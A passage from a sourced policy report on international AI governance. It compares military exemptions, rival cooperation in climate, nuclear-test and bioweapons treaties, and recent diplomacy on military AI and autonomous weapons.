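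Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the national security clause a blanket exemption and notes that it applies regardless of who does the work, so it can cover a private contractor. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, objects that in tense times a government can define almost anything as national security. Kyoto's exemption was harder to apply so broadly, because a government claiming it had to cite a multilateral operation or a sale of fuel for international transport.

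The United Nations has gone furthest in excluding military AI. In August 2025 it created a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly adopted their *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) without a vote, agreeing that both bodies' activities "are limited to the non‑military domain".

The wording became stricter during the negotiations. In the United Nations draft of June 2025, only the resolution itself "focuses on" non-military AI, which might have left the panel free to look at military systems later. By the draft of 17 July, the limit also applied to the work of the panel and the dialogue. The July wording restricts study and discussion, whereas Kyoto's negotiators exempted some military emissions from limits but still asked countries to report them. The UN has a separate track for military AI, which began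 with the *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024).

Some of these exemptions reflect limits on an institution's legal powers rather than concessions to the military. The Council of Europe's founding statute excludes defence from its remit, and the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. Neither body could easily have written rules for armed forces even if its members had wanted them.

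### What an exemption can buy

The best argument for an exemption is that without one, there may be no agreement, or one that a military power soon leaves. A government that has promised nothing about its armed forces cannot violate the agreement through what they do. The exemption also removes an influential opponent at home, the military. Pentagon officials were prominent in the American delegation at Kyoto and came away fairly content, although they had first asked for much more.

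Some exemptions also serve other countries. The Clinton administration did not want emissions targets to deter any state from joining a peacekeeping mission or to give allies a reason to withhold fuel. In AI, a separate civilian process could let governments agree on how to test models or report accidents while their talks on weapons make no progress.

Military concerns were not the main reason the United States stayed out of Kyoto, so that result doesn't settle whether a military exemption would bring states into an AI agreement. An exemption has a better chance of working if military advantage is a state's main reason for refusing. But an agreement with that exemption would not cover the activity in which, according to the sceptics, the state is most likely to take risks.

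### How much is left outside

An exemption from climate rules does harm in proportion to the emissions it covers. A tonne of carbon dioxide from a fighter jet warms the planet as much as a tonne from a lorry, so a regime that exempts 1 per cent of emissions leaves 1 per cent of the problem unaddressed. Other sectors can compensate by cutting a little more.

AI risks do not add up in this way, because a single system can cause a disaster, and extra care with other systems cannot make up for it. In an invented example, a country has 100 advanced AI systems and exempts five of them. If all are equally dangerous, the rules leave out 5 per cent of the risk. If each exempt system is ten times as dangerous as each of the others, the rules leave out about a third.

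Military AI systems could well be more dangerous than the average AI system. Some control weapons, enemies try to deceive them, and secrecy keeps outside experts from testing them. But armed forces want weapons that obey commands. Private companies also build most frontier AI for civilian customers, and as long as they do, civilian rules can cover most frontier models, including many that armed forces later use.

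An exemption also makes the resulting harm hard to measure. A quarter of a century after Kyoto, researchers still could not say whether armed forces caused 1 per cent of global emissions or more than 5. They could make estimates because armed forces publish some fuel and energy data and the emissions from a litre of fuel are known. Outsiders would have no comparable data for estimating the danger from AI systems that a government keeps secret.

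### The same model under a defence contract

Military and civilian fuel emissions are fairly easy to separate, because an aircraft burns each litre on one flight and an accountant can assign the emissions to one category. Military and civilian AI are harder to separate. A developer can copy a model any number of times, so a hospital and a military cyber command may use exactly the same weights.

The AI Act covers a hospital's copy of a model but not a copy that a defence ministry uses only for military purposes. This exemption does less harm if the developer has already tested the model for the civilian market, since the ministry benefits from those tests too. The ministry benefits less if its copy is different, for instance because the developer has retrained it to carry out requests that the civilian version refuses. It gets no such benefit if a company builds a model under a defence contract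 and never sells it to anyone else.

Between rivals, a broad exemption could undermine the whole agreement. Suppose two countries agree to test every model above a certain size but exempt military programmes. Either could avoid testing by moving its most advanced training runs to a military data centre. The other could not check the work there without the kind of inspection the exemption was meant to prevent.

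A narrower exemption would depend on the stage of work instead of the customer. States could accept safety tests and incident reports for every model above the threshold, because at that stage a general-purpose model has no settled use, and exempt only what armed forces do with it afterwards. They could keep targeting software and war plans secret and still warn each other of a system that had escaped control. But the test results may themselves be military secrets. A government that tests whether a model can break into power stations learns both how dangerous the model is and how useful it would be in a war.

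## Can military rivals cooperate on a shared danger?

Military rivals sometimes agree to limit their weapons rather than exempt their armed forces, and a few of these agreements have lasted for decades. In 1988 the Soviet Union let American scientists measure a nuclear explosion inside its test site. At the time, it was also hiding a large biological weapons programme from the United States, in breach of a treaty it had helped to write. The Soviet Union faced the same rival in both cases, so rivalry alone can't explain why it kept one agreement and broke the other.

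### Climate talks between Washington and Beijing

In November 2014 the United States and China announced their climate targets together. According to the White House's *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change and Clean Energy Cooperation*, the United States would cut its net greenhouse gas emissions to 26–28 per cent below the 2005 level by 2025. China would aim for its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030 and for non-fossil sources to supply about 20 per cent of its energy by then. Each country chose its own targets, and none were legally binding.

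The United States and China continued to compete militarily while they cooperated on climate change. In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping described their climate work as "a new pillar in their bilateral relationship" in the *U.S.-China Joint Presidential Statement on Climate Change* (USC US-China Institute, 2015). The next month, the US Navy sent a destroyer close to one of the artificial islands China was building in the South China Sea, some of which had military airfields. China has since roughly reached the energy share it promised, years early. American emissions were only about a fifth below the 2005 level when the 2025 deadline arrived.

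The two governments made another joint declaration in November 2021, at the UN climate conference in Glasgow. They planned a working group that would meet regularly, and China said it would write a national plan to reduce methane, a powerful greenhouse gas.

Nine months later Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims. China responded by cancelling three sets of military talks and suspending cooperation in five other areas, including drugs, crime and climate change (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures*, 2022). The two governments had said at Glasgow that they would meet regularly, so the suspension was a defection, though from a political declaration rather than a treaty.

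Beijing suspended climate talks with the United States as a form of issue linkage, in which a state makes cooperation on one matter depend on concessions or conduct in another. In *China suspends climate talks with US*, published in the state newspaper China Daily, Hou (2022) defended the move by citing a climate expert who called political trust a fundamental premise of any cooperation between the two countries. John Kerry, then the American climate envoy, objected that the suspension punished the whole world instead of the United States.

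Linking issues can also make agreements possible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an upstream state would lose 4 by releasing river water worth 7 to its downstream neighbour. It has no reason to release the water unless it gets something in return. If the neighbour gives up 2 to supply natural gas worth 5 to the upstream state, the upstream state gains 1 and the neighbour gains 5. *Energy resources and the risk of conflict in shared river basins* looks for such bargains among pairs of states that shared a river between 1945 and 2001, and finds that they were most likely to cooperate when the downstream state had energy to trade for water. But a quarrel over gas can then stop the water too.

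The climate talks contained no bargain of this kind. Neither country's emissions policy depended on them, so Beijing could make its protest without giving up much.

For the same reason, the break seems to have affected little beyond the talks themselves. President Biden signed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history, 11 days after the suspension. China kept its goals of peaking carbon emissions before 2030 and reaching carbon neutrality before 2060, and in 2023 it installed more solar power than any country had ever installed in a year. It also approved many new coal plants, but that surge followed power shortages in 2021 and is hard to blame on Pelosi's visit. If the talks had continued, they might still have helped, for instance by leading China to publish its methane plan before November 2023.

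Biden and Xi agreed to resume the talks when they met in Bali in November 2022. A year later their governments issued the Sunnylands statement. They launched the working group, supported a worldwide tripling of renewable energy capacity by 2030, and said that their 2035 targets would cover all greenhouse gases. In September 2025 Xi announced such a target for China, a cut of 7–10 per cent from peak emissions. By then Trump had ordered the United States out of the Paris Agreement for a second time, and his administration had not continued the joint work. The two countries are left mostly with national policies that each can pursue or drop without the other.

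The military channels took longer to recover, even though they exist to prevent accidents that would hurt both sides. One of the three cancelled dialogues dealt with safety at sea. The week Beijing ended it, Chinese forces were exercising in six zones around Taiwan and firing missiles over the island, according to OPB's *China halts climate and military dialogue with US over Pelosi’s Taiwan visit* (2022). UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Beijing also suspended a hotline that August. The two countries agreed to reopen it in November 2023 but used it little. Their defence officials held the first meeting of a new working group on crisis communication in November 2026.

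*AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026) reports that American diplomats, drawing a lesson for AI, cite the 2022 break in climate talks as an example of China manipulating dialogue for political gain. It also says that public discussion of AI in China can reflect a suspicion that American laboratories use safety concerns to control how the technology develops.

### Measuring each other's bombs

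The joint nuclear tests of 1988 grew out of a long dispute over alleged cheating on a test limit. In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The treaty did not enter into force until 11 December 1990, according to the Arms Control Association. Both governments said in 1976 that they would respect the limit in the meantime, but some American officials came to believe that the Soviet Union was exceeding it.

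Those who alleged Soviet cheating drew their evidence from instruments that record earthquakes. The Geophysical Institute's *Nuclear Test Detection* reports that they put the Soviet yields at between 260 and 800 kilotons. The seismologists Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes examined the seven largest Soviet explosions from 1976 to 1982 and concluded that all were close to 150 kilotons.

Geology explains much of the gap. Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion with an equation of the form

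m = a + b·log₁₀(Y),

where m is the magnitude they measure, Y is the yield in kilotons, and a depends on the rock. The rock beneath the Soviet site in Kazakhstan carried seismic waves better than the rock beneath the American site in Nevada. If b is 0.75 and a is 0.35 higher in Kazakhstan, an analyst who uses the Nevada value will overestimate Soviet yields by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or nearly three. A lawful test of 150 kilotons will then look like one of about 440.

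*The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, accused the Carter administration of withholding facts about Soviet tests that seemed too large. The Reagan administration would not support ratifying the treaty unless the Soviet Union accepted better verification.

In December 1987 the two governments agreed to settle the technical question by experiment. The American method, CORRTEX, used a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it spread through the rock, and instruments recorded how fast the cable shortened. Scientists could calculate the yield from the speed of the shock wave. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September.

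The experiment required each country to admit the other's weapons scientists to a secret site, but neither had to give up any weapons, and both continued to develop them. On the day of the Nevada explosion, a White House statement said the United States must continue testing for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons (Reagan Library, 1988).

The governments then agreed on rules for future tests. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017) says that planned tests above 35 kilotons would be open to on-site inspection, and that the other side could measure the yield of those above 50 kilotons. The US Senate approved the treaty 98 to 0, according to The Reagan Vision's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)*. The experiment helped bring this about, but the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes it as a product of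 the thaw that followed Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985. A more hostile Soviet government might never have let the Americans in.

The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test in October 1990, seven weeks before the treaty took effect, so the Americans never used the new verification rules there. If Sykes and Cifuentes were right, the Soviet Union had already been respecting the limit for years. Better verification let Washington believe that Moscow was complying, which the treaty also needed to survive the Senate, but it did not make Moscow comply.

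A recent dispute shows how much such an offer depends on politics. The United States accuses Russia of conducting very small nuclear tests, which would violate the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions but has not entered into force. *Reducing Tensions Over Nuclear Testing at Very Low Yield* (De Troullioud de Lanversin, Fichtlscherer and von Hippel, 2023) reports that in June 2023 an American official proposed that the United States, Russia and China observe one another's experiments with radiation detectors. Neither Russia nor China had replied by mid-October, which was unsurprising given the war in Ukraine, the tension with China and the lack of a formal written proposal.

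Analysts also disagree about how much such tests matter. De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues cite a scientific review that found no significant advantage in tests below one ton. Schneider (2025), in *President Trump Is Correct About Adversary Nuclear Testing*, argues that secret testing could be very significant, but part of that argument concerns tests of up to 500 tons.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

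The Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it in April 1972 and ratified it in 1975. Soviet leaders had already decided in secret, sometime between 1969 and 1971, to build a new generation of these weapons, using genetic engineering to make germs more suitable for war. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, contrasts this decision with President Richard Nixon's announcement in November 1969 that the United States would end its own offensive programme.

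Military rivalry was part of the reason for the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises a finding by Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg that in the late 1960s the US government ran a deception campaign falsely implying that it had a secret biological programme. The campaign may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped their weapons work. But Zilinskas also describes a motive unrelated to any foreign threat. Soviet biology had fallen behind, and its scientists appealed to the armed forces' interests to win support for genetic engineering.

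The programme was easy to hide because biology is dual use. A factory can grow bacteria for vaccines or for weapons, and the convention allows research for defence. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and plants with a civilian cover. One of its factories, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have made anthrax by the ton.

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The US government alleged a weapons accident, which the American biologist Matthew Meselson doubted. The National Security Archive notes that other scientists thought a leak could have come from lawful defensive work. Meselson later led the research in Russia that traced the outbreak to the laboratory.

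Some American accusations were unreliable, which made the true ones easier to dismiss. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* correctly said that the Soviet Union was maintaining an offensive programme. It also accused the Soviets of supplying toxins for use in Southeast Asia, but Meselson and other scientists found that much of the supposed poison was bee droppings. The convention had no inspectors to check such claims. A state could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

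The decisive evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who fled to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme. Years of lying had made it harder for Soviet officials to start telling the truth. When the Foreign Ministry suggested in January 1990 that the two sides exchange some information, the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict the Soviet claim never to have had biological weapons, according to internal Soviet documents that Hoffman (2010) published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*.

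The British and American ambassadors protested privately in May 1990. In August the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, who had signed the agreement on the joint nuclear experiment two years earlier, told his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons". Western experts who visited some of the sites in January 1991 left more suspicious than they had arrived. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted the violation in 1992 and ordered the offensive work to stop. Under Vladimir Putin, officials again claim that the programme was purely defensive, and Zilinskas thinks that parts of it continue.

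This is the sceptics' strongest example. The Soviet Union signed a treaty about a danger to everyone, violated it on a vast scale for two decades, and avoided proof because the technology had civilian uses. The case fits the sceptics' second step, on secrecy, very well. Its timing fits their fourth step less well, because Soviet leaders had already decided to cheat when they signed, rather than signing in good faith and defecting when the danger became plain. A negotiator who feared this pattern in AI would need to worry about what a state was hiding when it signed, as well as what it might do after a frightening incident.

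The United States faced an equally large rival, yet it gave up its biological weapons and did not resume production after the Biological Weapons Convention. Nixon's government considered the weapons unreliable and thought its nuclear weapons were a sufficient deterrent. The commitment was therefore easier for the United States than for the Soviet Union, because the American armed forces valued biological weapons less.

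### The ban on weather warfare

From 1967 to 1972 the United States seeded clouds over Southeast Asia, hoping that heavier rain would wash out North Vietnamese supply routes. The operation later became public. In July 1974, at the Moscow summit that also produced the limit on nuclear tests, Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed to discuss a ban on such methods. Their governments presented identical draft treaties the next year.

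The resulting Environmental Modification Convention opened for signature in May 1977 and took effect in October 1978. Its members promise not to damage one another by deliberately manipulating natural processes, for example by causing storms or earthquakes, if the effects would be "widespread, long-lasting or severe". Any one of these three conditions is enough for the ban to apply. Negotiators understood "widespread" to mean several hundred square kilometres and "long-lasting" to mean several months, or about a season. The convention does not ban research, peaceful weather modification or small-scale military use, so rainmaking like that in Vietnam could still be lawful in some cases.

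The United States, Russia and China are all members of the convention, and no government has formally complained that another broke its rules. When Iraqi troops set fire to hundreds of Kuwaiti oil wells in 1991, Iraq had signed the convention but not ratified it, and lawyers disagreed about whether burning oil counted as manipulating a natural process.

States have probably kept the convention because none has a weapon useful enough to justify breaking it. An army can't reliably steer a hurricane, and even one that could would risk the storm turning back on its own country. Verification is too weak to explain why states have complied. A member may ask for a committee of experts to investigate, or complain to the Security Council, but it would be very hard to prove that a storm was an attack. The case shows that rivals can rule out a military technology before it matures, but not whether they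 would keep the promise if the technology began to work.

### What statistical studies can add

Four cases are a small sample, and statistical research does little to make up for that. The closest studies don't examine whether rivalry makes states less likely to join environmental agreements or to comply with them.

In *Environmental Peacemaking and Environmental Peacebuilding in International Politics*, Ide asked the reverse question, whether agreements reduce rivalry, using 3,164 dyad-years (one pair of states in one year) from 1946 to 2010. Rivals that signed a water or conservation agreement with concrete provisions for working together were significantly more likely to reconcile in the following five years. Ide qualified this result after comparing 20 cases and conducting six closer case studies. An agreement had no effect unless reconciliation had already begun, and it was usually not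 the main cause. Rivals may therefore sign such agreements partly because they are already becoming less hostile, which would also fit the nuclear experiment of 1988.

Tir and Stinnett (2012), in *Weathering climate change*, studied states that had signed river treaties between 1950 and 2000. Water scarcity raised the risk of military conflict between them, but treaties with stronger institutions, such as joint monitoring and procedures for settling disputes, offset the increase. Every pair in the sample already had a treaty, so the result cannot show whether rivalry keeps states from signing one. It also does not show whether states complied with their treaties, since two states can avoid a war while both ignore their water quotas.

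*Disasters and the Dynamics of Interstate Rivalry* reports a less hopeful result. Between 1900 and 2010, sudden natural disasters shortened the time between rivals' military disputes, especially when the rivals had serious unrest at home and several other enemies. The paper proposes that leaders who have handled a disaster badly pick a fight abroad to distract the public. A frightening event can make rivals more aggressive even when it has no military value.

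Ide and Detges (2018) noted in *International Water Cooperation and Environmental Peacemaking* that very few studies had compared cases systematically. None of these results measures how often military rivals break environmental promises, and the sceptics' prediction depends on that rate.

### Why some of the agreements held

| Agreement | What a rival could check | Military cost of keeping it | Result |
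|---|---|---|---|
| US–China climate talks | Attendance, and emissions data | None | China suspended them over Taiwan, then resumed |
| 150-kiloton test limit | Yield, roughly, from abroad | Small | Apparently kept, despite accusations |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Very little | Large for Moscow, small for Washington | Soviet Union violated it in secret |
| Environmental Modification Convention | Very little | Almost none | No formal complaint |

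Verification matters most when a state has something to gain by cheating. Neither the Biological Weapons Convention nor the Environmental Modification Convention had inspectors, yet a great power is known to have violated only the first. The Soviet Union broke that convention while respecting the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. Foreign instruments would have detected an illegal test, but an illegal fermenter looked like a legal one. The test limit also restricted the Soviet armed forces less, since they could keep developing smaller warheads, so it is unclear which difference explains why the Soviet Union kept one agreement and broke the other.

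The climate talks show that cooperation can break down even when it requires little military sacrifice and is easy to check. Beijing broke off the talks over a dispute unrelated to climate. By contrast, the test limit survived the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, although talks on banning all nuclear tests stopped the following year. A government keeps a limit by continuing not to do something, and breaking it would harm the government's own interest in being trusted. Talks need both sides to turn up, so either can stop them overnight and restart them later, which makes suspending them a convenient way to protest. An AI safety regime consisting mainly of meetings and hotlines would have the same weakness.

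Insulating an agreement from other disputes also has a drawback, because a government that never lets a violation disturb the rest of the relationship gives up one of its few means of punishing a cheat. President George H. W. Bush did not mention the biological programme to Gorbachev when they met at Malta in December 1989, weeks after Pasechnik's defection, because they had Germany's future and much else to discuss. His silence helped protect other negotiations, but it also let Moscow go on lying with little consequence.

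Rivals have found it easiest to share safety measures that reveal little about their weapons. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). The first locks were simple enough to explain without giving away anything sensitive. The paper also cites the joint nuclear experiment. The cable used at Semipalatinsk was acceptable because it measured the size of an explosion without exposing the design of the bomb. Bucknall and colleagues think verification research may be one of the safer subjects for rivals to work on together in AI. An AI equivalent of the cable would have to confirm that a developer had carried out the agreed safety tests without exposing the model's weights,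 and perhaps without revealing the results.

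## Have the military powers accepted limits on military AI?

The United States, China and Russia have accepted no binding rule specific to military AI. All three have endorsed some general principles, and American and Chinese leaders have reportedly agreed twice that people should stay involved in certain military decisions. The record consists of abstentions and promises that are easy to keep, so it provides little evidence about the sceptics' prediction that states will break their promises once they become hard to keep.

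### What the armed forces are building

The Pentagon wants AI in both its weapons and its command posts. It issued three memoranda on AI and innovation on 9 January 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The strategy memo commits the armed forces to becoming "an 'AI-first' warfighting force" and lists seven priority projects, GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports. One of them, Swarm Forge, tests tactics for fighting with and against swarms of autonomous drones. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) to help commanders plan campaigns and manage battles.

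On 30 September 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which he called "a four-star combatant command with service-like authorities" in a speech quoted in The National's *Pentagon to form new autonomous warfare command for drones* (2026). A four-star general or admiral will lead it, and it will be able to develop and buy equipment much as the Army and Navy do. The United States has 11 combatant commands and last created one in 2019, for space, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). Each service will also set up a component of the command, as Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

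The Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. According to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, it is due to be created about a year after its announcement. In the meantime, a new manager for unmanned systems oversees the existing drone and counter-drone offices under the Pentagon memo *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*. U.S. Southern Command, a regional headquarters, had already given the same name to a separate body, which it announced in *Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

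The Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in fiscal year 2027, about 240 times the previous $226 million. All the drone and counter-drone lines in the request total nearly $74 billion, according to Inside Government Contracts. Congress decides how much of this the Pentagon gets.

Not all of that money would buy autonomous weapons, since a person can steer a drone and choose its targets. Conversely, a rule about drones would not cover some of the most important autonomous systems. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is itself a weapon system, whatever delivers the explosive.

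China publishes much less about its programmes and budgets, so the United States can look like the only country rushing to develop military AI. But China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and Xi Jinping called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities in his report to the Communist Party congress of October 2022. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, told the American state broadcaster VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act faster than its adversaries. If he is right, both armed forces want AI to help commanders decide, and each has a reason to shorten the time people spend on a decision.

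### Three summits on responsible military AI

In February 2023 the Netherlands held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. South Korea and Spain hosted the next two. Each summit produced a document that states could endorse, and none of the documents is legally binding.

| Summit | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | More than 50 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
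| Seoul, September 2024 | More than 60 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 40 by late February, later 45 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

Most of these figures come from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. The later total for A Coruña is a count of the names in the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Russia is not on that list, and the Dutch had not invited it to the first summit.

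The third document lost support even though its demands were not much greater than those of the earlier two. In September 2025, a commission of experts set up through the summits had made five main recommendations. The negotiators at A Coruña left out three of them, including a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Of the 85 states that attended, fewer than half had endorsed the document three weeks later. RSIS links the loss of momentum to worsening relations between the United States and China, and to new disputes between the United States and Europe, including one over Greenland.

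Each refusal to endorse was an abstention. By endorsing the 2023 principles, the United States and China had not promised to endorse the next set, and they could stay out without withdrawing their earlier support. Still, the trend is discouraging. China dropped out in 2024 without a change of leader, while the United States dropped out after Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden.

Military need does not seem to be enough to keep a state from endorsing the principles. Spain's list includes Britain, France and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons, and Ukraine, which depends on drones to fight a war. These governments evidently thought they could endorse the principles and keep arming.

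### The talks on autonomous weapons

The longest-running negotiations concern lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets on their own once a person has activated them. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person may not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when and where. The laws of war, including the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm, already apply to these weapons. States disagree about whether the weapons also need rules of their own.

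The military powers have discussed limits on military AI for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members. The members add a protocol for each kind of weapon they want to control, and a protocol binds only the states that join it. A 1995 protocol bans blinding lasers, and the United States, Russia and China have all joined it, so military powers have accepted a binding ban on a new weapon before. They gave up little by doing so, because the ban still lets armies use lasers against sensors and for aiming.

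#### What the experts agreed

From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts on autonomous weapons worked on what its chair called "a set of elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2026). On the last day, 4 September, Le Poidevin (2026) reported that opposition from the United States and Russia had made agreement doubtful. A later United Nations transcript confirms that the group nevertheless adopted its report by consensus that day.

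The experts agreed that a responsible human chain of command should control autonomous weapons. Armed forces should limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, and should be able to stop or disable the weapons where feasible. They should also guard against bias in data and models, and against "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's judgement too much. People cannot transfer their responsibility to a machine. The experts did not count a weapon as autonomous if the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the timing.

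The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) objected that the group had only confirmed general principles of existing law and not agreed on any prohibition. The ICRC wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behaviour nobody can predict. The second ban had broad support, but the final report did not include it.

#### Four versions of a mandate

In November 2026 the convention's members met in Geneva to decide what to do with the experts' work. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, compares the main proposals with the decision in the UN's adopted text.

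| Version | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Brazil and five other states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted | An instrument of undecided legal nature | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

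In its working paper of 4 November, the United States gave several reasons for avoiding a binding text. Governments could revise a voluntary document as technology changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. The United States also argued that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. If the claim about civilians is true, a broad ban could lead to more civilian deaths. The claim is hard to check because public information often does not show how far a person was involved in a particular attack.

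Russia's objections are less well documented. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, said only that some delegations rejected the word "negotiate". Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, names the United States and Russia as opponents of a binding agreement. The fullest account comes from Magnus Løvold, who writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. According to Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and its chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind.

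On the last night, according to Løvold, the majority gave up first a protocol and then any firm promise of binding rules. At about two in the morning, the screen showed a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. The UN's final document does not name the states that objected, but it records that the members failed to adopt an agenda or rules of procedure.

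The text they adopted requires the experts to write an instrument by consensus and to recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. This goes a little further than the previous mandate, which covered only elements of an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying that the path to a binding instrument is "still open". But any single member can block one in 2028. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) points out that the consensus rule tends to produce agreements that go only as far as the most reluctant state will accept.

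#### China's position

China supports a treaty in principle but does not champion one. In October 2025, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", and said states should first agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon and on the scope of the regulation. It also called the convention the most appropriate forum. This position lets China keep the decision on when to begin negotiations. According to published accounts, China was not the state that stopped a treaty, and under the consensus rule it had no need to object in November once others had done so.

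The effect of a ban on autonomous weapons depends on which weapons it covers. In a 2022 working paper, China proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and listed their features, including killing indiscriminately and being impossible to stop after launch. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so a treaty limited to it would leave both countries free to build almost everything they are now planning.

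China has also supported rules in broader terms. At the previous review conference, in 2021, its envoy Li Song called for international rules on military AI and opposed using the technology "to seek absolute military superiority", according to the South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*. Statements like these do not commit China to giving up anything specific.

#### Votes in the General Assembly

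The General Assembly can act by majority, without a veto, so its votes show where states stand. On 29 October 2026 its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge the convention's members to move to negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that North Korea had boasted of a new AI-enabled torpedo by the time the conference opened.

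The United States has changed its position on UN resolutions about autonomous weapons. In 2023, under Biden, it voted for the General Assembly's first one, though that text asked for little more than a report on states' views. Its votes since then cannot count as defection, because such resolutions do not bind even the states that support them.

### Two understandings between leaders

The most specific promises have come from presidents rather than conferences. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and each government included this in its own written summary of the meeting. The commitment was political, and they signed no joint text and arranged no verification, but others can hold both governments to it because both published it.

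Neither government has wanted to make human control a rule for all states. In 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of using AI in connection with nuclear weapons, and every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained, according to an RSIS commentary. RSIS attributes such resistance to these states' desire to stop others from setting conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. A government can promise human control to one rival and refuse to discuss it with 190 other states without contradicting itself, but the votes suggest that both governments want to decide the terms of the promise themselves.

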